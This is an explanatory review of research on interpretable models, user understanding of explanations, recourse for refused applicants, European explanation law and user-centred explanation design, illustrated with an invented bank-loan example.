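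The program started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Thirty-seven people could improve it only by labelling more messages. The other 40 could also see which words it used and how much each one counted, and could add words, remove them or change their importance. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases.

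| Average result | Labelling only | Explanations and word editing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score at the end | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score after retraining with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who could edit words produced a better classifier than people who could not, using about a quarter as many labels, and each of their actions improved it about twice as much. However, when Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, those from the group with more labels did better. This suggests that a bank's staff would gain less from editing a model by hand when they have years of repayment records than when a type of loan is new and has few records.

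The experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing the explanations from the benefit of being able to edit words, because one group had both and the other had neither. The measured difference in understanding is also probably larger than the real one. The group with explanations had a sheet showing the important words during the test, so part of their higher score may come from reading it. They still scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about how folder size affected predictions. The results also may not apply to tasks such as predicting loan defaults, because few people know as much about what makes a borrower default as they do about which words relate to hockey.

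### Data scientists who missed planted errors

The most important contrary evidence comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). Caruana was one of the researchers, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of additive models. The team interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then watched 11 others at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Six of the 11 had an additive model with its graphs, and five had a black box with SHAP explanations.

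The researchers altered the data to create four of the problems and raised the other two through their questions:

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the average age, 38, replaced the real age | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of job appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features both recorded education, so each looked less important | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
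| A model trained on data from 1994 might not work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Each of the 11 participants had four chances to find a problem in the data, one for each altered feature. They found the problem in only 11 of the 44 cases, even though the questions directed them to the relevant features and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding it.

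The false ages produced a visible spike at 38. One participant using the additive model saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

This is strong evidence that a readable graph doesn't make an error obvious, even to people who build models for a living. No group worked without the graphs, so it doesn't show that they were useless. Most participants were also unfamiliar with the dataset, whereas the physicians who questioned the pneumonia and sepsis curves knew what those curves should look like.

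Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw the additive model's graphs and others saw SHAP explanations. For about half the people in each group, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

People with the additive model answered questions about the graphs more accurately than people with SHAP and found the task less demanding. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. These results favour additive models, although the two groups saw different models as well as different types of graph. But few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the models or the tools. About two thirds rated the model ready for use, and people who saw the false names did not give significantly lower ratings.

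Only 1.9% of them could accurately describe the score axis on the graphs for single features, and nearly half didn't understand it at all. Some thought the scores were the model's predictions. That mistake could lead someone to read a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance of a high income, when it means only that the feature adds 0.3 to the total.

In an analysis that Kaur and colleagues had not planned in advance, people with more machine-learning experience read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Some experienced people relied on intuition and saw nothing wrong. Still, the analysis suggests that skill affects both how well people read the graphs and whether they act on what they see.

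### How practitioners check their explanations

Of the 43 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues in 2026, 18 had used readable models in a recent project. Nine of these had used nothing else, and the other nine had also used post-hoc methods. Respondents could name several ways in which they had checked whether their explanations were correct:

| Check | Readable models only (9 people) | Post-hoc methods (34 people) |
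|---|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 5 | 15 |
| Made sanity checks suited to the problem | 4 | 13 |
| Ran a user study | 3 | 4 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 0 | 12 |
| Did not check | 0 | 8 |

None of the nine used a quantitative measure, which is reasonable because such measures often test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Some of the nine apparently thought the question was whether the explanations were useful to experts. Still, three of them said they had not known how to check the quality of their explanations.

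Comparing a model with expert knowledge works well for catching patterns that would surprise any doctor, such as the one for asthma, but it is much less likely to expose a wrong pattern that looks plausible. If a recording error led a model to give too much weight to age, an expert might approve the curve because it rose in the expected direction.

We can't estimate how common these practices are from nine respondents. Even in a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%. These respondents were also volunteers, all with at least three years of experience in machine learning. Their answers can help researchers decide what to ask in a larger survey, but they don't show that people who use readable models test them more carefully.

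### What a developer can do with a readable model

Suppose the bank's additive model shows the risk of default falling after a customer's third late payment. A developer can see from the graph that this is odd, but not why it happens. Someone in the collections department might know that the bank moves these customers to an easier repayment plan. As with asthma, the model has learned the risk under special treatment, so it would underestimate the risk for new applicants who wouldn't get that treatment.

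Readable models are most useful when one feature has a strange effect and the developer can ask somebody who knows why. The developer needs to understand the score axis and consider how past decisions shaped the data. The colleague in collections doesn't need to know statistics, but has to see the graph. Without such a colleague, the developer may invent an explanation for the fall in risk, as participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues did for other odd patterns.

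Once they agree on the cause, the developer can change the curve in minutes and see exactly how each applicant's score changes. With a black box, the developer would have to alter the data or retrain the model, then check whether that changed anything else. But the developer still needs evidence about customers who did not get the easier plan to choose the new curve.

The graphs are less reliable for finding errors in how staff recorded or combined the data. Every curve can look reasonable even when the data contain duplicate categories or overlapping features, and a developer may find these problems faster by checking the data directly. The bank also should not approve a model just because its graphs look sensible to its developers. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who saw the wrong feature names were not significantly less willing to deploy the model than people who saw the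 right ones. The bank could measure how well its own developers find errors by planting some in a copy of its data and giving the graphs to only half of the developers.

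## What people affected by a decision can do with a simple model

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, whether the bank made a mistake, and what would change its decision. Defendants and patients have similar questions. An officer can overrule a model and a developer can repair it, but the people affected by the decision can usually do neither, and most have no training in statistics.

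### Reasons and remedies from a points table

In an invented example, a bank approves anyone with at least 100 points. A 23-year-old applicant gets 88:

| Feature | This applicant | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | €9,000 | 33 | 60 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | 20 | 30 |
| Age | 23 | 10 | 25 |
| Late payments | None | 15 | 15 |
| Savings | €5,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 88 | 140 |

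The bank can take its reasons straight from the table. The applicant lost 27 points for debt, 15 for age and 10 for a short time in the job. To find a remedy, the applicant divides the shortfall by the points that each unit of change would add. Every €1,000 of debt repaid adds 3 points, so

12 points ÷ 3 points per €1,000 = 4, or €4,000 of debt to repay

The points lost for age would more than cover the shortfall, but the applicant can do nothing to recover them except get older.

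Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, call the ability to change a model's decision in this way recourse. They look for the set of changes *a* that minimises

cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

where *x* is the applicant's record, *f* is the model and *A*(*x*) contains only changes that this person could make. Someone can gain a degree, for example, but not lose one. The cost measures how hard the changes are. For a linear model, a computer can find the cheapest changes or prove that none would work, which took less than a tenth of a second in the researchers' tests.

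Repeating the search produces a list of alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. If a full year in the job earns all 30 points, the applicant could also wait four months, which adds 10 points, and repay €1,000, which adds 3, for a total of 13.

Proving that no change an applicant could make would reverse a decision requires the model itself. A calculation on a surrogate would describe the surrogate's decision, and surrogates can be least faithful to the model for refused applicants. Ustun and colleagues say that a local approximation like LIME's might find a change that works, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

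### What the sum takes for granted

The division assumes that the applicant can change one feature without changing the others. Suppose the 10 points for savings require at least €3,000 in the bank. If the applicant repays €4,000 from savings, the debt score rises by 12 points but the savings score falls by 10, and the total is only 90. A letter that mentioned only the debt would have been bad advice. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this problem in flipsets that omit some of the model's features, and suggest listing the features that must not change or recommending a slightly larger change as a buffer.

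The sum is also correct only if the model stays the same. If the bank retrains it or raises the pass mark to 105 while the applicant is paying off debt, €4,000 will no longer be enough.

Most importantly, the points don't show what causes people to repay. Repaying €4,000 is certain to add 12 points, but it may not make the applicant more reliable. People with little debt may repay their loans because they are cautious, and an applicant who borrows from a relative to clear the debt doesn't become more cautious. Ustun and colleagues distinguish features that affect creditworthiness, such as income, from "ancillary" ones that people can easily manipulate, such as their presence on social media.

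A flipset, which lists changes that would reverse a model's decision, can include harmful advice. In one published example, the changes listed for a 28-year-old refused credit included going from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one. Following that advice would improve the applicant's score but damage their finances. The model probably gave that feature an odd weight because it also counted other, overlapping kinds of late payment.

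The assumption that a model's inputs cause the outcome matters even more for patients, because they want better health rather than a better prediction. A model might class someone as low risk at a lower body weight, but losing weight through illness would not make that person healthier.

### Readable models that leave people no remedy

A model can be readable and still offer no recourse. The Florida rule list begins by predicting arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. A 19-year-old defendant can understand this rule, but nothing he does will change the prediction before he turns 21. Ustun and colleagues argue that a model using age and criminal history should let defendants reverse the prediction by clearing their record, since otherwise some of them would get that prediction because of their age alone.

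Making a model simpler can also remove recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of linear models on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, using a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Strengthening the penalty hardly affected accuracy, but it removed features that people could change, so some customers no longer had any way to get approved. Those who still had a way needed to make larger changes. The median customer had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under a weak penalty, for instance from the 50th to the 70th, and by 39 under a strong one.

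The researchers don't claim that sparsity generally has this effect, and one experiment couldn't show that it does. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted. Nobody can undo a default, but the bank could instead record whether the customer had defaulted recently, so that the penalty would eventually expire.

A second experiment compared two equally readable linear models. The researchers trained one on 112,500 people and the other on the same data without anyone under 35, then adjusted both to approve 10% of people. To be approved, the median young adult would have had to shift by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. An applicant could read every weight in the second model without discovering this difference, because measuring it takes data on many people.

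### What laypeople learn from seeing a model

Applicants also have to understand what the bank shows them. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of understanding with 199 people recruited online, about 70% of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. The study used a linear model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 attributes such as test scores.

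A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other participants saw applicants' profiles with the model's decisions. Some could browse 20 fixed profiles, while others could change the values in a profile and see how the decision changed. Half the participants in each of these two groups also saw a bar chart of how the model added up the weighted attributes.

All participants then took a 12-question quiz. They had to predict decisions, choose the change that would help an applicant most, and say how certain attributes affected the result. The researchers hid the names of some attributes so that people could not rely on what they already believed about admissions.

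| What people saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles and workings | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles and workings | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues report that showing the workings added 1.09 correct answers and that adjustable profiles added 2.06. These figures seem to include the control group in the baseline. Comparing only the four groups that saw profiles gives smaller gains of about 0.7 and 1.6. By the paper's own figures, the group with fixed profiles and no workings did not do significantly better than the control group, although Cheng and colleagues write that all four groups did.

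Seeing how the model worked helped participants, but trying out changes helped them more. This is a mixed result for simple models, because a bank could also let applicants try out changes on a neural network. The adjustable profiles also took longer to use. Participants apparently had the profiles available during the quiz, so some may have looked up answers by entering the case they were asked about. Even so, the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong. The researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on education or technical literacy.

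Trust barely differed between the groups. One participant thought the model was probably reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others wanted to plead their case to a person, or thought a model would miss exceptional circumstances. These are objections to letting a model decide at all, and seeing its weights does not address them. No participant was waiting for a real admissions decision, so the study can't show how a rejected student would react. More trust would also not necessarily be good for someone who has reason to contest a decision.

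Another danger is that people may overestimate what they have learned. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people in the United Kingdom four kinds of explanation of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. Half saw explanations of a logistic regression, and half saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models were readable, and every explanation was faithful to its model.

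For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One concerned information that the explanation contained. These are the shares who judged it correctly:

| Explanation | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The model itself, as a formula or tree diagram | 50% |
| A change in two features that would have given a low-risk result | 53% |
| A bar chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% |
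| A map of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the complete model was not much help to many of these readers.

The other statement could not be inferred from the explanation. The bar chart, for example, showed how important each feature was but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk, so it could not support a statement about direction. At most 39% of participants recognised this kind of gap, and they did so most often with the explanation that described a change in two features. With the bar chart and with the model itself, people who missed the gap were more confident than people who noticed it. Participants also missed more gaps when the model was a tree.

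An applicant told to wait four months and repay €1,000 could easily make the same mistake and conclude that job history was the main reason for the refusal, although debt and age each lowered the score more. The mistake matters if the applicant wants to contest the use of age.

The 39% figure may exaggerate the problem. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to half the questions, but participants chose it for fewer than two in eight, so they may have been reluctant to use it. The test is also debatable for the complete model, because a reader can calculate a great deal from the whole formula. But that objection doesn't affect the results for the bar chart, and similar charts are commonly used to explain models to the public.

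### Handing over a formula or explaining a decision

European law distinguishes between disclosing a model and explaining a decision. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

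The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if its model is complicated, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. For a credit profile, the Court added, it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data.

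This last suggestion resembles recourse but is broader, because it could include changes that nobody can make. Telling the 23-year-old that a 40-year-old would have passed can help them contest the decision, but not get the loan. It also answers the kind of contrastive question that Miller found people ask.

The ruling does not require simple models. A bank could rerun a black box with different data and report the results. A points table would make this easier. A bank that sent the applicant the table, their own points and a short explanation might well comply, but the Court did not consider such a case. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank whose officers make the decision may fall outside it, depending on how much they rely on the score.

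The European Union's AI Act covers more of these decisions. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output. They can do this if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

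Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending regulation postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, those that assess creditworthiness. For systems of this type, the amended *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, until 2 December 2027. It does not postpone Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank might argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

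In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send people they refuse a notice with the principal reason for the refusal. Ustun and colleagues point out that such a notice may give a person nothing to act on. A bank could truthfully give debt as its reason without mentioning that repaying €4,000 would be enough for approval. They propose adding a flipset to the notice. Sending the flipset alone would be a mistake, because an applicant who read only "repay €4,000" would never learn about the 15 points lost for age.

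### Experts who read the model for other people

The evidence on lay readers is a poor argument for keeping models secret. Most people can't check a company's accounts either, but they benefit when auditors and journalists do. In the Austrian case, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the formula, the customer's value on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of the scores the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after it calculated hers. The court thought that only this information would allow anyone to check the firm's account, which already seemed to contradict the refusal.

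A formula that doesn't explain a decision to the customer may therefore be what an expert needs. The Court of Justice left open the possibility of disclosing it. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

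Publishing the model would let people outside the courts check it too. If the COMPAS court score had been a published points table, ProPublica could have seen whether it used race without a surrogate model. ProPublica would still have needed data to find out whether other features stood in for race. Ustun and colleagues mention that people in Germany have tried to reverse-engineer the Schufa credit score by crowdsourcing.

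With a model's weights and a sample of records, a consumer group could run audits like those by Ustun and colleagues. It could discover that a feature for past defaults permanently prevents some people from being approved, and press the bank to replace that feature. A single applicant could not discover how many others were in the same position. Simple models have an advantage here because the proof that someone has no recourse works for linear models and for rule lists that can be written in linear form.

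Lenders have some reason to resist publishing a model, since competitors could copy it and applicants could manipulate its ancillary features. Auditors also need records of real people, which raises privacy problems that publishing the weights does not solve. And an audit helps the 23-year-old only if somebody has the time and money to do it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues that consumers must be able to challenge decisions that affect them individually. To challenge a refusal, the applicant still needs a letter giving the reasons for it, the data behind those reasons and the changes that would lead to approval.

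## Designing explanations from the user's task

A loan officer and a refused applicant need different things from an explanation, so critics of simple models would start with the user's task and then choose the explanation. The result is a human-centred explanation, which designers base on what a particular user needs to do and then test with that user. Designers can be wrong about what helps, so this approach needs the same kind of evidence as a points table does.

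The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the decision. Designers watch who makes it, how much time they have and what they already know about the case.
2. Collect the questions that users ask. An officer might ask why a score is so high, and an applicant might ask what would lower it.
3. Choose what to show. This could be the whole model, a few of its features, its past results or only its output.
4. Test the design on the decision task, and compare it with showing the output alone.
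5. Revise the design and test it again.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, use users' questions to determine the explanation technique, the design and the evaluation. They demonstrated this process on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare. Designers can start from a ready-made list of questions, but such lists have gaps. The list in *Questioning the AI* (2020) was based on a survey of existing explanation techniques, so it is weighted towards questions that those techniques can answer. A child-protection worker, for example, may want to know what will happen to a child if nobody investigates, which no description of a model can tell them.

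### A risk score for child-welfare teams

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) followed most of this procedure in *Sibyl*. They worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate in a Colorado county. The county was introducing a model that predicts, with a score from 1 to 20, how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. The model was a LASSO regression with 461 features. This is a simple linear model whose training pushes many weights to zero, but the workers saw only the score.

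The researchers first watched teams work without the model. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each report, much of it weighing risk factors against factors that protected the child. Three teams then reviewed past reports with the model's score. They tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their intuition, and one team said it did not understand the score well enough to use it accurately.

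Zytek and colleagues drafted five screens and revised them after talking to the workers. Thirteen workers then tried four of the screens and reported which ones helped, in 73 case reviews:

| Screen | Workers' reaction to the draft | Helpful in |
|---|---|---|
| How much each factor raised or lowered this score | Most interesting of the five | 91.8% of reviews |
| How the score would change if a factor changed | Might look like advice about what to do | 16.4% |
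| Past cases with the same score | Too much information during a decision | 20.5% |
| Which factors matter most overall | Too much information during a decision | 0% |
| What happened in similar cases | Could bias decisions | Removed before the test |

The preferred screen used SHAP. For a linear model, if one treats the factors as independent, the calculation is short:

contribution = weight × (this child's value − average value)

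In an invented example, each earlier report adds 0.2 to the model's total, and the average child has five reports. A child with two reports gets 0.2 × (2 − 5) = −0.6, so having fewer reports than average lowers the predicted risk.

By watching and questioning the workers, the designers found problems that a penalty on size would have missed. The workers said "factor" instead of "feature". The designers avoided the phrase "positive contribution", because an increase in a child's risk is bad news. The model represented age both as a number and as a set of bands, which could appear to contradict each other, so the designers merged them on the screen. They also cut the default list to ten factors after workers complained about seeing hundreds.

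This is a good account of how to find out what people want to see, but it doesn't show that the screens improved decisions. The workers judged helpfulness themselves, the factor data were synthetic, and nobody reviewed cases with the score alone for comparison. The most common reason workers gave for trusting the model was that it agreed with them, which doesn't help them find its mistakes. Grimon and Mills ran a stronger test by randomising access to a similar score and counting injuries to children. A county could test the screens the same way.

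### Changing how rules look

Designers can also change how a model's output is presented without changing the model. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues did this in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (2025), using a model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Its 301 rules combine numerical conditions, and several rules can apply to one patient. The researchers grouped related conditions into factors, such as smoking, and scored each factor's relevance. Thirty people, some of them AI experts, compared the raw rules with a radar chart and a ranked list of factors. They rated both new displays as significantly easier to interpret and more useful than the rules.

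The ratings don't show whether the new displays would help anyone judge a patient's risk better, and the displays omit some information. For example, a patient's list might give body mass index a weight of 85% without indicating whether it raises or lowers the risk.

The weights may also be misleading. Suppose seven rules of equal length and coverage apply to a patient, and a factor appears once in *k* of them. The published formulas give the factor less relevance as *k* × ln(7/*k*) rises. This quantity is 0 for a factor in all seven rules, 1.95 for a factor in one rule and 2.24 for a factor in four. The display would therefore rank a factor in one rule above a factor in four, although the researchers intended the opposite. People who rate only how clear a chart looks could not discover this problem.

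### Letting readers' speed choose the model

When Lage et al. let people guide the search for a model, they replaced the penalty on size with the time people needed to predict a model's output:

interpretability score = average of (maximum time − mean response time)

The average runs over a sample of cases, and a higher score is better. Timing people on every possible model would take far too long, so the method has a computer do most of the work:

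1. Train hundreds of decision trees and keep the accurate ones. For a dataset about mushrooms, the trees had to classify at least 95% correctly as edible or poisonous.
2. Give people one of the trees, and time them as they predict its output for several cases.
3. Use the measured times to estimate the times for similar trees that nobody has tried, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
4. Test the tree with the lowest value of estimated time minus uncertainty, then update the estimates and repeat.

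Suppose the estimate for one tree is 14 seconds with an uncertainty of 1, and the estimate for another is 16 seconds with an uncertainty of 5. Subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate gives 13 and 11, so people try the second tree next. It is probably slower, but it has a better chance of being very fast.

Response times fell over ten rounds on both the mushroom and census income data. The search settled on trees with few nodes and short paths for mushrooms, and on a tree with few features for the census. By the end, people were about as fast as with the best trees found by optimising the usual counts, but the designers did not have to know in advance which count to use. In simulations, optimising the wrong count could put the best tree far down the list, and measuring the right quantity on a few cases worked better than measuring the wrong one precisely.

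The participants in the main experiment were machine-learning researchers. A pilot with online workers failed because their times varied too much for the method to be affordable. Speed in a simulation task is also a weak guide to good decisions. Lage et al. note that designers could use another measure, such as how often people detect errors. That would be a better target for a bank, but it would cost more, because an accurate model makes few errors and officers would have to review many applications to find enough of them.

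### Letting people adjust the prediction

Some people reject a model because they have no say in the result. The bicycle experiment by Bohlen and colleagues tested both this and the effect of visible curves. One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and working without them. A second group had the same choice but could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. A third group always saw the predictions and could change them freely.

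Of those who could make limited adjustments, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept it unchanged. This was a much larger difference than the one the curves made. People with more control also made smaller errors:

| Control over the prediction | Average error, curves visible | Average error, curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 bicycles | 137.0 bicycles |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
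| Unlimited | 96.6 | 102.7 |

The effect of control was statistically significant and showed no sign of depending on whether participants saw the curves. But much of the gain probably came from more people using the model, since those who declined it never saw its predictions. These errors were all larger than the model's own, so even people with unlimited control typically made its predictions worse. Only 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions.

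Letting people adjust an accurate model's predictions is therefore a good way to get them to use it, but the experiment gives little evidence that this improves their judgement. A bank that let officers adjust an estimated risk by a few percentage points could expect fewer of them to ignore the score, but it would still need to check whether their changes helped.

### Showing people what happened next

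Knowing how past predictions turned out may affect people more than knowing how the model made them. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made their predictions alone, then revised them after seeing a model's. Some also saw LIME or SHAP explanations, some learned the real outcome after each couple, and some got both.

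Learning the outcomes increased the weight people gave to the model's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each experiment. The estimated effects of the explanations were about half as large or smaller, and were not reliable. The table shows how much people's average error fell once they saw the model's predictions:

| | Outcomes hidden | Outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14.6% | 18.5% |
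| SHAP, for the model as a whole | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| LIME, for each couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Seeing outcomes had a modest benefit that was statistically significant only in the first experiment. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment. Because they were post-hoc, the result leaves open whether a readable model would have done better.

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had 609 people play the manager of a bread shop who orders stock each day without knowing the demand. People who received a readable model's advice without details of the model followed it 45.2% of the time. Those who saw a tree diagram of how the model reached its advice followed it 39.9% of the time. Those who also read the reasons for its design followed it 35.7% of the time,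 a significant drop. Most would have earned more by following the advice. The researchers suspect that seeing the calculation made people think they could do better themselves, much as the allocators at Tapestry seem to have thought.

Another group saw the model's running profit beside their own. They followed the model's advice 48.2% of the time, not significantly more often than the group without details, but they trusted the model more. The researchers recruited most of this group four months after the others, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

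Outcomes are harder to show at a bank. An officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns what a refused applicant would have done. Single outcomes can also mislead. If the model estimates a borrower's risk of default at 12% and that borrower defaults, the estimate may still have been right. Yet in an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that people trusted the model less after following it had made their answer worse. A summary of many loans, such as how often borrowers with 2 points defaulted, would be more informative.

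### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argued that AI systems should often not make a recommendation. Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which a system gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and lets them choose. Miller accepted that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

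Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures each feature's weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log(P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*))

Here *h* is a hypothesis, such as "this applicant will default", and *x* is the value of one feature. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, 40% of defaulters have late payments but only 10% of people who repay do, which gives late payments a weight of log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. 20% of defaulters and 50% of the others have savings worth three months' repayments, which gives savings a weight of log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. For an applicant with both, the weights add up to 0.47 in favour of default.

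An officer could easily misread that total because it leaves out how common defaults are. If one applicant in ten defaults, the odds of default are 1/9 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.18, or a 15% chance. The applicant will probably repay, even though the evidence points towards default. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by using data in which every answer was equally common, but a bank would have to show the base rate too.

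In one study, laypeople judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence with the recommendation hidden, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation. The third group made better decisions than the other two. It relied less on wrong predictions than the group with recommendations, but rejected slightly more correct ones. These results favour evaluative AI, the approach tested with the third group, but that group also had more information than the first, so the improvement may not have come from removing the recommendation. The third group also focused more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge, which could be a disadvantage for an officer who knows something the model doesn't.

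In a newer experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some received recommendations from a system that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people required before saying yes:

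*c* = −½ × (Z(*H*) + Z(*F*))

*H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a distance from the center of a bell curve. Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a *c* of 0. Someone who accepts 84% and 50% has a *c* of −0.5. If half the themes are real, the first person is right 69% of the time and the second 67%, but the second accepts many more false themes and misses fewer real ones.

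Recommendations lowered *c*, the threshold for flagging a case, by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with them. Evidence alone made no significant difference, though people took 48.5 seconds per decision with it, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. It isn't necessarily harmful, because people were very cautious to begin with (*c* = 1.16). A lower threshold may also be better where missed cases do more damage than false alarms, so a child-welfare team and a criminal court would want different thresholds.

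Evaluative AI is promising for decisions where people have time to think. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI requires more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, still present it as a long-term research agenda.

### Language models as stand-ins for users

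Testing with people is expensive, so some researchers use language models to rate explanations instead. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), language models rated all 989 explanations of film recommendations, while the study with people could cover only 100.

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness, while taking the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. They compared some of its ratings with those of 48 people. The correlation across 32 pairs of average ratings was 0.69, which looks encouraging.

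However, the 32 pairs come from only four explanations, each rated on eight qualities. The correlation could be high because people and the language model both give higher marks for clarity than for transparency, even if they disagree about which explanation is clearer. Agreement on single qualities ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability (how much an explanation would help someone take the right next step). With four items, two random rankings agree perfectly one time in 24, so neither extreme is reliable. But actionability is the quality closest to what practical users need, and the study provides no evidence that a language model can judge it.

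Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues say that their method does not replace human evaluation and suggest using it to screen large numbers of explanations. This use is reasonable for finding confusing wording. But even if the method's ratings matched people's ratings perfectly, they would not show whether an explanation improves decisions.

### Objections to testing with users

User testing is slow. Zytek and colleagues needed a year to design screens for one county, and a bank might retrain its model several times in that period. Results may also apply only to the people tested. For example, a blind doctor can't use a radar chart that sighted doctors like. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 evaluations of explanations with users and found only one that included people who reported a visual impairment. In their own small trial, simplified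 explanations seemed easier to follow without sight than detailed ones, which tentatively supports simplicity for these users.

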